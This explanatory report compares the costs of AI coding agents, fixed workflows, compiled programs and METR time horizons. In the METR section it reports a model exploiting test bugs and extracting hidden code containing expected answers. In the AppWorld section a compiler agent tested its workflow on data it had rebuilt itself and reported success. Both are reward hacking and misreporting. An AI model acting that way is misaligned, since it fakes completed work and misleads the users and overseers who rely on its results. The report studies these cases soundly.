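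Yang and colleagues used the Agentless workflow to prepare a model, Kimi-Dev, to work as an agent. They first trained it to find faults, write patches and write tests within the workflow, then trained it further on about 5,000 recorded agent runs. As an agent, it fixed 48.6% of the issues in one attempt, almost the same as the 48.0% it had fixed in the workflow with a single patch and test. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) still used a simplified version of Agentless to train and evaluate a family of models.

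As models improved, developers could simplify the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. SWE-agent had special commands for searching and editing files. Its minimal variant, mini-SWE-agent, has only a standard command line, and *SWEnergy* (2025) notes that it relies on the model alone to decide the order of commands. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (October 2026) named mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands as the two widely adopted scaffolds. A small scaffold lowers the cost of assembling an agent because developers have much less to design and maintain.

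*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) shows roughly how much the scaffold still matters. With the model MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent fixed 75.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and a more elaborate team of agents called icat-agent fixed 79.4% for slightly more money. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figures were 56.2% and 64.6%. Changing the model made a difference of 15 to 20 percentage points, compared with four to eight for changing the scaffold.

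Part of the rise in scores may be due to models having seen the answers. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), OpenAI warned that solutions to Verified tasks were increasingly likely to be in training data, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An agent with a command line can also come across the answer in the project's version history. Before each run, Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2, removes the parts of that history that don't lead up to the starting code, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905* page. On SWE-bench Pro, icat-agent with GPT-5.4 fixed 67.4% of the issues, compared with 61.1% for Claude Code and 59.1% for mini-SWE-agent. It cost considerably less per issue than Claude Code.

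### Both methods on the same models, with costs

Xiang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They collected 500 issues from projects written in Rust, a programming language whose strict rules many programmers find difficult, and tested four scaffolds with four models. The table shows the results for OpenHands and Agentless, with cost per fix calculated as before.

| Model | OpenHands | Agentless | Cost per fix, OpenHands | Cost per fix, Agentless |
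|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.2% at $3.81 | 7.2% at $1.47 | $17.97 | $20.42 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6% at $1.85 | 5.4% at $0.89 | $28.03 | $16.48 |
| o4-mini | 6.8% at $1.23 | 7.8% at $0.61 | $18.09 | $7.82 |
| Qwen3 | 5.0% at $0.35 | 3.2% at $0.35 | $7.00 | $10.94 |

With Claude, the agent cost 2.6 times as much per issue but fixed almost three times as many issues, so it cost less per fix. With o4-mini, Agentless fixed slightly more issues than the agent at half the price. The better choice can therefore depend on the model, even for the same tasks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ratios between the methods are probably a better guide to 2026 than the dollar amounts.

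The size of the fix also matters. Across all four models, the agent, OpenHands, fixed 48 issues with patches of up to 15 lines, and the workflow, Agentless, fixed 43. With patches of 16 to 150 lines, OpenHands fixed another 57 and Agentless another 14. Rust fixes are much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 140 lines across nearly ten files, though half have about 40 lines or fewer.

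Large fixes are harder for Agentless because it can't return to an earlier phase. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that when an Agentless patch fails validation, the procedure can't improve it or look for the fault elsewhere. An agent can use each failure to decide what to try next. When OpenHands with Claude reproduced a bug, it ran its test for that bug an average of 4.7 times while working on the fix. Its success rate dropped by 42% when Xiang and colleagues stopped it from reproducing bugs.

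Xiang and colleagues had to adapt Agentless, which was written for Python, by adding instructions and tools for running Rust projects. Some of its poor performance may come from this change of language. A direct solution made for one kind of task needs more engineering when the task changes, which means paying part of D again in the break-even rule. OpenHands also needed new instructions, but the researchers didn't have to build new tools for it.

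### How evaluations came to include cost

The missing prices in the 2024 comparison were typical of the time, since leaderboards ranked agents by success rate alone. In *AI Agents That Matter*, published in July 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argued that this practice had led developers to build needlessly complex and expensive agents. On a set of short programming problems, they compared elaborate agents with simple methods, such as asking the model again when its program failed the example tests. The simple methods were about as accurate and often much cheaper.

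Kapoor and colleagues recommended reporting cost and accuracy together. They also separated the fixed cost of tuning an agent (G in the break-even rule) from the variable cost of running it (g). A developer can spend more on tuning up front to make every later run cheaper.

Many of the same researchers later set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records each agent's cost and success rate. In 2025 they reported 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. In most of their comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy. Later work on the economics of agents, such as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), cites both projects.

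The same accounting applies to methods that generate many answers and pick one, as Agentless does. Developers price a model's use by the token, a unit of text. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) found that such methods often use three to five times as many tokens for small gains on tasks that depend heavily on tools, though the gains were much larger on school mathematics problems. Bug fixing depends on tools, but Agentless gains a lot from its many patches, perhaps because it can run tests to choose among them.

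### Anthropic's advice

Anthropic's engineers reached a similar view from their work with customers. Their December 2024 guide, *Building effective agents*, recommends "finding the simplest solution possible" and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the result. For many applications, a single well-prepared call to a language model is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. The guide warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Anthropic earns money when people use its models, so its advice to use them less is more credible than advice to buy agents would be.

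The guide puts coding among the best uses for agents because tests give an agent feedback and the number of files to change depends on the task. The Rust results fit this advice, since the workflow was competitive on short patches but fell behind the agent on longer ones. But the advice doesn't cover the choice of model, and a team using o4-mini would have done better with the workflow even on these unpredictable tasks.

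The guide also treats the choice as a matter of degree. A workflow can sort incoming requests and send each to a different procedure or model, so that easy requests don't use expensive computing. If an agent keeps getting the same kind of request, its owner can turn its successful runs into a workflow. Much of the work in building an agent goes into its tools. While preparing an agent for SWE-bench, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the main instructions. The model kept making mistakes with file locations after moving to another folder, until the engineers changed the tool to require the full location every time.

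### Narrow tools for a general agent

A general agent can use direct solutions as its tools. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated software company, where agents manage projects, share files, handle code and write to simulated colleagues. General agents usually do such work in a web browser, by reading pages and clicking on them. *TheMCPCompany* instead gave them more than 18,000 small tools, each for one operation, such as merging a code change. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software.

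No model can usefully read 18,000 descriptions at once, so the agent had a tool search function. Across six models, it scored an average of 5.39 points higher than the browser agent and cost $2.06 less per task. When the researchers gave it the right tools for each task, it scored 13.79 points higher than the browser agent and cost $2.29 less, a saving of 54%. These figures imply that the browser agent cost about $4.24 per task and the agent with the search function about $2.18. GPT-5 did nearly as well searching for tools as it did when given the right ones, but smaller models often failed to find what they needed.

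Building the tools is a fixed cost. The researchers converted the existing programming interfaces of three services into tools, including almost 17,000 for Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. For two other services, they had to write some or all of the tools by hand. If a company spent $5,000 on such work, a saving of $2.06 per task would recover it after about 2,430 tasks. Those tasks could be of many kinds, since a tool for merging code can be used in any job that involves merging code. This is an advantage over a direct solution, which has to recover its cost on one kind of task.

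Even with a tool for each step, the best models failed almost completely on the hardest work, seven complex Azure tasks that the researchers wrote. One task was to repair a broken web application that depends on several connected services. The models misidentified the fault, gave up after one failed solution, or carried out only part of the repair. As in a difficult bug fix, the agent had to work out which steps to take.

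### A test in which general agents scored zero

*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) reports a much worse result for general agents. It compares five general baselines with specialized agents on five main tasks, under time and memory limits. One baseline, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting, as OpenHands does. Three of the baselines succeeded every time on a question-answering task, but all five scored 0% on product substitution, code generation, web shopping and travel planning, where the specialists scored between 66.7% and 100%.

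The baselines seem to have lacked information and tools they needed. The specialists contained rules for their own field, and the one for code generation could look up the documentation of the software it had to use. Madiraju and Madiraju themselves attribute the baselines' zeros to their lack of product catalogs, software documentation and structured tools. The experiment therefore can't show how a general agent with the same information and tools would do.

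It is unclear whether the baselines used a language model. The paper names no model for them, and it lists a ReAct run on the question-answering task as taking 9.8 milliseconds and costing nothing. The paper attributes the low cost to stored search results, but a call to a large model normally takes far longer than 9.8 milliseconds. A working general agent should also find bugs at least as often as a travel-planning specialist, but on one of the additional tasks the specialist found bugs in code 41.7% of the time, while the general baselines again scored zero.

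The statistics are weak too. Each result comes from three random seeds, and the confidence intervals for three of the four specialist scores run from 0% to 100%. The travel specialist's success rate is 100% in the abstract but 83.3% in the results table. The paper also proposes a score that lowers an agent's success rate when the agent exceeds its budget, but the specialists all stayed within budget, so the score left every result unchanged. The budget figures also seem to contain a unit error, because a run of 142 milliseconds appears as 79% of a three-minute limit when it is less than 0.1%.

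The paper's introduction gives a more informative example than the zeros. An online shop needs to suggest a replacement when a product is out of stock. A ReAct agent using GPT-4 chooses well 78% of the time at $0.12 per request, while a specialist does so 83% of the time at $0.002. If the specialist cost $5,000 to develop, as in the invented break-even example, it would pay for itself after about 42,000 requests. But the general agent would be too slow for the shop at any price, because it takes 3.2 seconds and the shop needs an answer within 200 milliseconds.

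## Recurring tasks: turning an agent's work into a fixed program

When a person can rent a finished agent for less than a cent per job, only the direct solution still has to be built. For example, they can rent the agent to move the alarms before every holiday, or pay once for a program that does it.

AI systems can now write such programs themselves. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Tianle Cai and colleagues had a strong model, GPT-4, write and test a small Python function for each kind of reasoning puzzle. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, then applied the function to new puzzles of that kind and did about as well as GPT-4 with the same tools. Newer systems turn a record of an agent's actions into a program. Researchers call this compiling, after the compilers that translate code into instructions a computer can run.

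### From recorded runs to a workflow

García-Carrasco and colleagues had an agent do three kinds of everyday task in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps: the alarm task, following all the artists in a genre who have enough followers, and deleting songs released before a certain year. For each kind of task, they kept traces of 14 to 17 successful runs. A trace records the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results.

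A second agent, the compiler, read the traces and wrote a workflow without being told what the task was. Each step either runs ordinary code, asks a model to choose from a list of options, or lets a model write freely. The compiler ran its workflow in the simulation, compared the resulting changes with those in the traces, and corrected the workflow until they matched. This took three to five minutes.

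Nearly all of the agent's work became code. The song workflow uses no model, because code can find the year and the word "before" in the request. The artist workflow uses a model only to identify which of the genres in the database the user means. The alarm workflow uses one only to identify the type of alarm and the direction of the change.

The workflows completed all 30 test cases and the agent completed 29. The median cost of a run fell from $0.0023 to $0.000023, and the median time from 46 seconds to 0.6. In its one failure, the agent set the alarms correctly but returned a time where the test expected no answer. With ten cases per task, a perfect score on a task is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The test cases used new accounts and dates, but every instruction had appeared in a trace, so they don't show how well the workflows would handle unfamiliar wording.

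When the compiler had only one trace, the alarm workflow succeeded in four cases out of ten and the song workflow in two. The compiler had treated the one type of alarm and the one way of comparing years it had seen as fixed parts of the procedure. Three traces were enough to correct this. In an early trial, the compiler rebuilt the artist data from the traces, tested its workflow on that copy, and reported that it worked. Another early workflow made all the right changes but never signaled to the system that the task was complete. The researchers added general rules against both mistakes to the compiler's instructions.

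### When the workflow pays for itself

Let C be the cost of building the workflow, a the cost of an agent run, and r the cost of a workflow run. The workflow pays for itself after C/(a − r) executions. This break-even rule applies to one kind of task and assumes the agent already exists. García-Carrasco and colleagues include the cost of both the traces and the compiling in C.

| Task | Building cost (C) | Agent run (a) | Workflow run (r) | Pays after | Cases available |
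|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | $0.110 | $0.002247 | $0.000023 | 50 runs | 25 |
| Alarms | $0.063 | $0.001573 | $0.000034 | 41 runs | 24 |
| Songs | $0.126 | $0.004111 | $0 | 31 runs | 27 |

The last column gives the number of distinct cases that the researchers could generate in AppWorld. If a user encountered each case once, none of the three workflows would pay for itself. But these numbers depend on how much variety the simulation offers, and real demand could be much lower or higher. A person who changes the alarms once a week would need more than nine months to reach 41 runs, while a company that did it for thousands of users would reach 41 in a day.

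A few minutes of human work can cost more than the alarm workflow saves, which is about $1.48 over 1,000 runs. If someone paid $40 an hour spends three minutes checking the workflow before its first use, C rises from $0.063 to about $2.06, and the threshold rises from 41 runs to about 1,340. For a task this cheap, the time saved on each run may be a better reason to compile than the money.

### Why another system paid for itself after about one reuse

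Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, report a far lower threshold. They tested their system, SkillCache, on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, office work and software engineering. Each task comes with a skill, which is a folder of instructions and files that explain how to do that kind of job. An agent does the task once, and a compiler turns the record of that run into programs, leaving any step that needs judgment in plain language. SkillCache then replays the programs in a fresh copy of the environment and sends any failures back to the compiler. On later runs, SkillCache calls the model only to supply an input, make a judgment or take over when a program fails.

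With Claude Sonnet 4.6, compiling all 87 tasks cost $67. Repeating each task once with the compiled programs saved $64, so compilation paid for itself after 1.1 reuses. With Claude Opus 4.8, compilation cost $116 and paid for itself after 1.5 reuses. The average score hardly changed with either model.

Different accounting explains part of the difference from AppWorld. Ni and colleagues don't count the first run as a building cost, because the user wanted that result anyway. Including it would raise their thresholds to about 2.3 and 2.8 reuses. Leaving the traces out of García-Carrasco and colleagues' figures would lower those thresholds to 32, 27 and 13 runs. Most of the gap would remain, because the cost of compiling relative to one agent run also differs.

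| Task or system | One agent run | Compiling one task | Compiling, in agent runs | Saved on each later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | $0.0022 | $0.070 | 31 | 99% |
| Alarms | $0.0016 | $0.041 | 26 | 98% |
| Songs | $0.0041 | $0.050 | 12 | 100% |
| SkillCache, Sonnet 4.6 | $0.90 | $0.77 | 0.9 | 82% |
| SkillCache, Opus 4.8 | $1.21 | $1.33 | 1.1 | 75% |

Each team used the same model for the agent and the compiler, so differences in model prices have little effect on the fourth column. On the long SkillCache tasks, Sonnet averaged about 24 model calls per task and processed 1.3 million tokens, so doing the job once cost more than compiling it. The AppWorld agent made only about ten calls, which cost a quarter of a cent, while its compiler had to read more than a dozen traces and test a whole workflow.

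The share of the plan that becomes code has little effect on the threshold. SkillCache leaves more work to the model than the AppWorld workflows do, yet it breaks even much sooner. If the artist workflow had saved only 82% per run, its threshold would have risen from 50 runs to 60. The share matters more after the threshold, when the user pays only for runs. Sonnet used 89% fewer tokens on repeated tasks when every step was a program, 78% fewer when some steps stayed in plain language, and 56% fewer when the compiler produced only written instructions.

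Ni and colleagues' main test also repeats exactly the same request, the easiest kind of repetition, so they wrote 66 altered requests for 24 tasks that the agent had completed successfully, with new data, renamed files or different wording. The token savings held up, at 82% with Sonnet and 72% with Opus, and average scores rose slightly. But three of the programs Sonnet compiled contained values copied from the original request and gave wrong answers when those values changed. The replay test can't catch this mistake because it reuses the original values. García-Carrasco and colleagues saw the same problem with a single trace, so paying for two more traces may be worthwhile when requests vary.

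The compiler also receives no information about whether the first run was correct. Sonnet's first runs scored only 0.54 out of 1 on average, which means many of the compiled programs cost less to run but repeat failed work.

Reusing work from other tasks can reduce the building cost, but that earlier work also had a cost. In *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied workflows whose steps still call a model. An automated search for a good workflow cost $22.50 for one set of mathematics problems. Their system, SWIFT, reuses patterns from earlier searches on other tasks and designs a workflow for $0.004. If the cost of those searches, about $112.50, is included, SWIFT would break even after roughly five new tasks. The patterns are useful mainly within a field. When SWIFT was given examples from the wrong field, such as programming examples for a mathematics task,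 its average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

### The cost of failed attempts

A break-even threshold calculated only from successful programs leaves out failed attempts. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted both in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* Their agents operate phone, desktop and web applications by reading the screen and clicking, which uses a lot of tokens. The researchers tried to compile seven kinds of task with three inexpensive models, and only 11 of 20 attempts produced a program that passed its checks. Those 11 programs paid for themselves after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 if the building cost includes the three recorded runs behind each program.

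Failed attempts can be the more expensive ones, because the compiler keeps making repairs until it reaches its limit. With a DeepSeek model, the median failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens and the median successful one 259,000. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of getting a working program is

C + (1/p − 1) × F

where C is now the cost of a successful attempt and F the cost of a failed one. With the DeepSeek medians and a success rate of 55%, this comes to about 1.65 million tokens, more than six times the cost of a successful attempt alone. The threshold rises by the same factor. This is only a rough guide, since the failures clustered in certain tasks. None of the three models could compile the task of saving a marker on a map, while all three managed to compile deleting a note.

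The programs that passed were more reliable than the agents they replaced. On 180 matched phone tasks, the programs succeeded 178 times and the agents 157. One program added all 30 calendar events correctly, while the agent it came from got 14 right.

Ming and colleagues then simulated several policies for deciding when to compile, using records of the order in which jobs arrived in two business and hospital processes and on Wikipedia. One policy was to try compiling each kind of task as soon as three traces existed, and it cost more than never compiling in all 12 simulations. Their own policy, PACE, compiles only when the expected savings exceed the expected cost, including the cost of failures, and keeps total spending to at most 125% of what the agent alone would cost. It reduced token costs by an average of 17%, far less than the 94% or more that a successful program saved per run, presumably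 because many jobs recur too rarely or are too hard to compile.

### Claims of almost immediate payback

*Separating Intelligence from Execution* (Parmar, 2026) describes a workflow that updates a database of everything running on a large cluster of computers. The workflow has 67 steps, many of which repeat for each part of the cluster, and it made about 2,000 tool calls in 42 seconds without an error. Parmar estimates that designing the workflow takes 54,000 tokens, about 4% of the roughly 1.25 million an agent would use each time it did the task. On these figures, the workflow saves tokens even if it runs only once.

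Parmar derived both figures from assumptions about the tokens used per step. The larger one assumes that the agent calls the model separately for each of about 2,000 operations, although a capable agent would write a loop for the repetitive ones. If it could do that with the same 54,000 tokens, the workflow would save nothing on the first run, and its threshold would be about one run instead of 0.04. Parmar is still right that a single request can contain enough repetition to justify a program. But the engine's workflows can't branch, so a task that requires a choice partway through still needs an agent.

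*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) automates tasks on websites with a single model call. The model reads a simplified copy of a web page and the user's instruction, then writes a plan that ordinary software follows. Each plan costs between $0.002 and $0.092. For comparison, Chundru estimates that using an agent to collect five facts from each of 500 profiles would cost $150, or $15 if the agent reused stored results wherever possible.

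These estimates also assume that the agent reasons through every profile separately, but the conclusion here doesn't depend on them. Even if the agent needed only $1.50 for all 500 profiles, the most expensive plan would pay for itself after 31 profiles. Reliability is a bigger concern. In Chundru's own small tests, the model produced a usable plan in 46 of 50 attempts at data collection but only 8 of 10 attempts at filling in forms, and a few of the usable plans gave wrong results. A person therefore reviews each plan and corrects it if necessary, but Chundru doesn't include that time in the cost. Five minutes of review at $40 an hour would cost $3.33, about 36 times as much as the most expensive plan.

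Ni and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on more varied work by compiling 84 tasks before any agent had done them. Compiling a task and running it once used more tokens than the ordinary agent on 58 of the 84. On 30 tasks the program used more tokens than the agent even when compiling was excluded, so reusing it would never save tokens. The compiler had to guess details that a trace would have shown. On 32 tasks a program failed visibly and the model had to recover, and on ten others a program returned a wrong answer with no error message. Chundru's compiler has an advantage here because its input at least includes the page, whereas this compiler received only the request and the skill.

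### When the website or the data changes

A program written for one version of a website may stop working when the site changes. Let h be the probability that a change breaks the program on any given run. The program then lasts 1/h runs on average and has to break even within that time. If breaking even takes 41 runs, h must be below about 2.4%. The site then has to stay compatible for more than nine months for a weekly job, but for less than half a day for a job that runs 100 times a day.

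Chundru considers such breakdowns negligible, arguing that companies redesign their sites only once or twice a year and that the plans identify buttons by stable labels. The system can call the model again to repair a plan, but Chundru hasn't measured how often this happens or how well it works. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) reports that about 5% of its programs, which look up answers on live websites, needed repair during the evaluation. An AI agent reread the changed pages and fixed every one. If each repair cost as much as the original program, repairs would add only about 5% to the building cost over that period, though a program in use for years would need more of them.

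Maintaining programs by hand costs more. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) estimates that testing a website with scripts takes $200 to $600 of engineers' time a month, even though the scripts can repair many broken steps automatically. A browser agent would cost $1,350 to $2,160 a month in model fees, plus up to $100 of an engineer's time. The scripts are cheaper at that volume, but the agent's fees grow with the number of tests, while the cost of maintaining the scripts depends mostly on how often the site changes. A team that ran a tenth as many tests would pay $135 to $216 in model fees, so the agent could be cheaper.

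Agents can also become less reliable when a website changes. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) took agents that had learned reusable skills on one version of a website and gave them the same tasks on a changed version. With one method, the success rate fell from 54% to 42%, and to 16% when pop-up windows also blocked the page. Most of this decline can't be due to outdated skills, because the agents used a learned skill less than once in every five tasks. The changed pages were harder for the agents themselves. A user whose program breaks may therefore find that the agent is also less reliable, just when it has to take over the job or repair the program.

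The most costly breakdowns may be the ones nobody notices. A program that can't find a button stops, and its owner can call an agent. But if a website starts listing prices without tax, a program that copies them will keep running and deliver the wrong numbers. Ming and colleagues' cost model assumes the system detects every failure, so it leaves out this kind of damage.

### Small models trained for one task

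Some recurring steps, such as deciding what an angry customer wants, need judgment every time, so code can't replace them. Another direct solution is a small language model trained for that one step. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that most of the model calls an agent makes are narrow and repetitive. They estimated that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They advised developers to record an agent's calls, group the similar ones, and train a small model on each group.

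Training adds a fixed cost that a short program doesn't have. Suppose preparing the data and training the small model costs $100, and the model can do the AppWorld agent's whole job at a tenth of the price. The agent costs an average of $0.0026 per run, so the small model would pay for itself after about 42,000 runs, compared with 31 to 50 for the compiled workflows.

Once a workflow exists, using a specialized model saves even less. García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced a model designed to choose from a list with a large general model. The workflows still completed all 30 test cases, while the average cost of a run rose from $0.000019 to $0.000132. With that difference, it would take about 885,000 runs to recover $100 of training. A service that sorts millions of messages a month could reach that number quickly, but a workflow that sets one person's alarms never would.

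As in the work of Cai and colleagues, a cheaper general model can also run programs compiled by a stronger one, without any training. Ni and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the programs that Opus 4.8 had compiled. DeepSeek's average score on the 87 tasks rose from 0.42 to 0.65, close to the 0.69 that Opus achieved with the same programs, and it used 80% fewer tokens than without them.

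## Tasks of many hours: what an agent costs as the work gets longer

A compiled program or a specially trained model repays its cost only if the same kind of task recurs, and long jobs often don't. For example, a company may need a broken payment system diagnosed once, which may take a skilled person a whole day. Nobody has a script ready for that, so the realistic alternative to an agent is to pay a person. The agent costs much less per attempt, but it is less likely to finish longer jobs, and failed attempts also cost money.

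### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task an agent can handle. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

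Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. The set has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averages the successful ones. The agents get the same instructions, and a program scores their results. For each agent, METR then fits a curve to the probability of success, p, on tasks of length t:

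log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A larger α means a more capable agent, and a larger β means that the probability of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted probability of success is one half.

Horizons have grown quickly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with horizons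 doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The longest horizons are rough estimates. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks that take more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Most human times in the November set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

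Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. These runs also distort costs, because a customer who pays for a faked success still needs the work done.

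METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers. An employee who knows the project would finish sooner and cost less. METR doesn't run fixed procedures like Agentless on these tasks, so its data can't show whether one would do the same work for less than an agent.

### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were staying affordable as their horizons grew. He defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of using it on a task as long as its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon. For example, if an agent has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. If horizons and costs per task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents keep their cost advantage over people. If costs grow faster, the longest horizons show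 what is possible, but at a price few would pay.

To see how an agent's cost changes with task length, Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money spent per task. METR's total spending would not show this, because METR keeps running each model until more computing stops helping, and sometimes far beyond that point. For people, the relation is almost a straight line, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job, but the models' curves flatten out. On each curve, Ord found the "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest and compared it with the cost at longer task lengths.

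| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 costs $525 per attempt and fails half the time, compared with a cost of $180 for a person.

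Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend. But he doubted the price data for OpenAI's models because METR seemed to have estimated it from the costs of an older model, o1. The true costs could be several times lower, so he warned against relying on the result that some models cost as much as people. He also had only a few models to compare, and hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date.

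### The reply: about 3% of what a person costs

A critic replied on LessWrong in 2026 that Ord's method doesn't give the real hourly cost of any set of tasks. Using METR's records of individual runs, the critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and divided it by what a person would cost for the same task. For each model, the critic included only successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. With current frontier models, the median run cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

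GPT-5's results show why the two methods give different estimates. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so success on a much longer task also raises it. Once the budget passes $10, most further growth in GPT-5's horizon comes from tasks of four to 16 hours. Ord's calculation therefore divides the price of roughly a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The critic estimated that this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the factor varies so much, it could also create a false trend.

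The critic's figures could be too low, however, because they include only successful runs. Suppose half the two-hour tasks need $1 of computing and the other half need $50, and an agent solves only the cheap ones. The median success then costs $1, which understates the cost of two-hour tasks in general. The critic acknowledged this and so relied more on the trend in costs than on their level. Adding the failed runs raised the median for OpenAI's early reasoning models but made little difference for most other models.

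A separate calculation with a spending cap is less exposed to this bias. The critic recalculated each model's horizon, counting a run as a success only if it also cost less than a set fraction of the human price. Horizons still doubled in 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was a quarter or a thirty-second of the human price. A company that stops every run at a thirty-second of the human price and succeeds half the time pays at most a sixteenth of that price, or about 6%, per success. This limit holds even if the agent solves only the cheap tasks.

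For a customer with a task of known length, the critic's method gives the more relevant number, because the customer pays for the tokens an agent uses, not the whole budget. Ord's curves still show that the last improvements in a model's horizon can be expensive. Total spending on agents is also rising fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), summarizing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. By comparison, a person at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. The increase since September can't settle the dispute, because researchers may have given agents more work or switched to more expensive models.

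### How failures add up

Beyond an agent's horizon, repeated failures can matter more than the price of an attempt. Suppose the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, an idea that Ord had proposed in an earlier analysis of METR's data. Success then halves with every additional horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays. Let h now stand for the 50% horizon, c for the agent's cost per hour of task length, and w for a person's hourly cost. An attempt at a task of length t costs c × t and succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h), so the expected cost per success is

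c × t × 2^(t/h)

A person costs w × t. The agent is cheaper as long as

t < h × log₂(w/c)

If c is 3% of w, the logarithm is about 5.1, so the agent stops being cheaper than a person at about five horizons. It costs 6% as much as a person at one horizon, 24% at three, and about 31 times as much at ten. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, so it stops being cheaper at about 61 hours of human work. If human times have the error that ErnestScribbler describes, that limit could be anywhere from 26 to 140 hours.

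Lower prices raise this limit only slowly. Making the agent ten times cheaper to run raises the limit from 5.1 horizons to 8.4, or from 61 hours to about 101. Doubling the horizon at the same price doubles the limit to 121 hours. At $40 an hour, Ord's best rate for o3, the limit is only 1.6 horizons, and at $350 an hour the agent costs more than a person even if it never fails.

The formula leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work. If a person has to review every attempt, and each review costs 5% of the human price for the task, an attempt costs 8% of that price in total and the limit falls to 3.6 horizons. The formula also assumes that failed runs cost as much as successful ones, that attempts are independent, and that a person always succeeds. The last assumption favors people, because METR's human times leave out failed attempts.

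### Is the chance of failure constant?

If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that it was roughly a fifth. For GPT-5, tdo quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which makes it less than a fifth. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate would predict from their 50% horizons.

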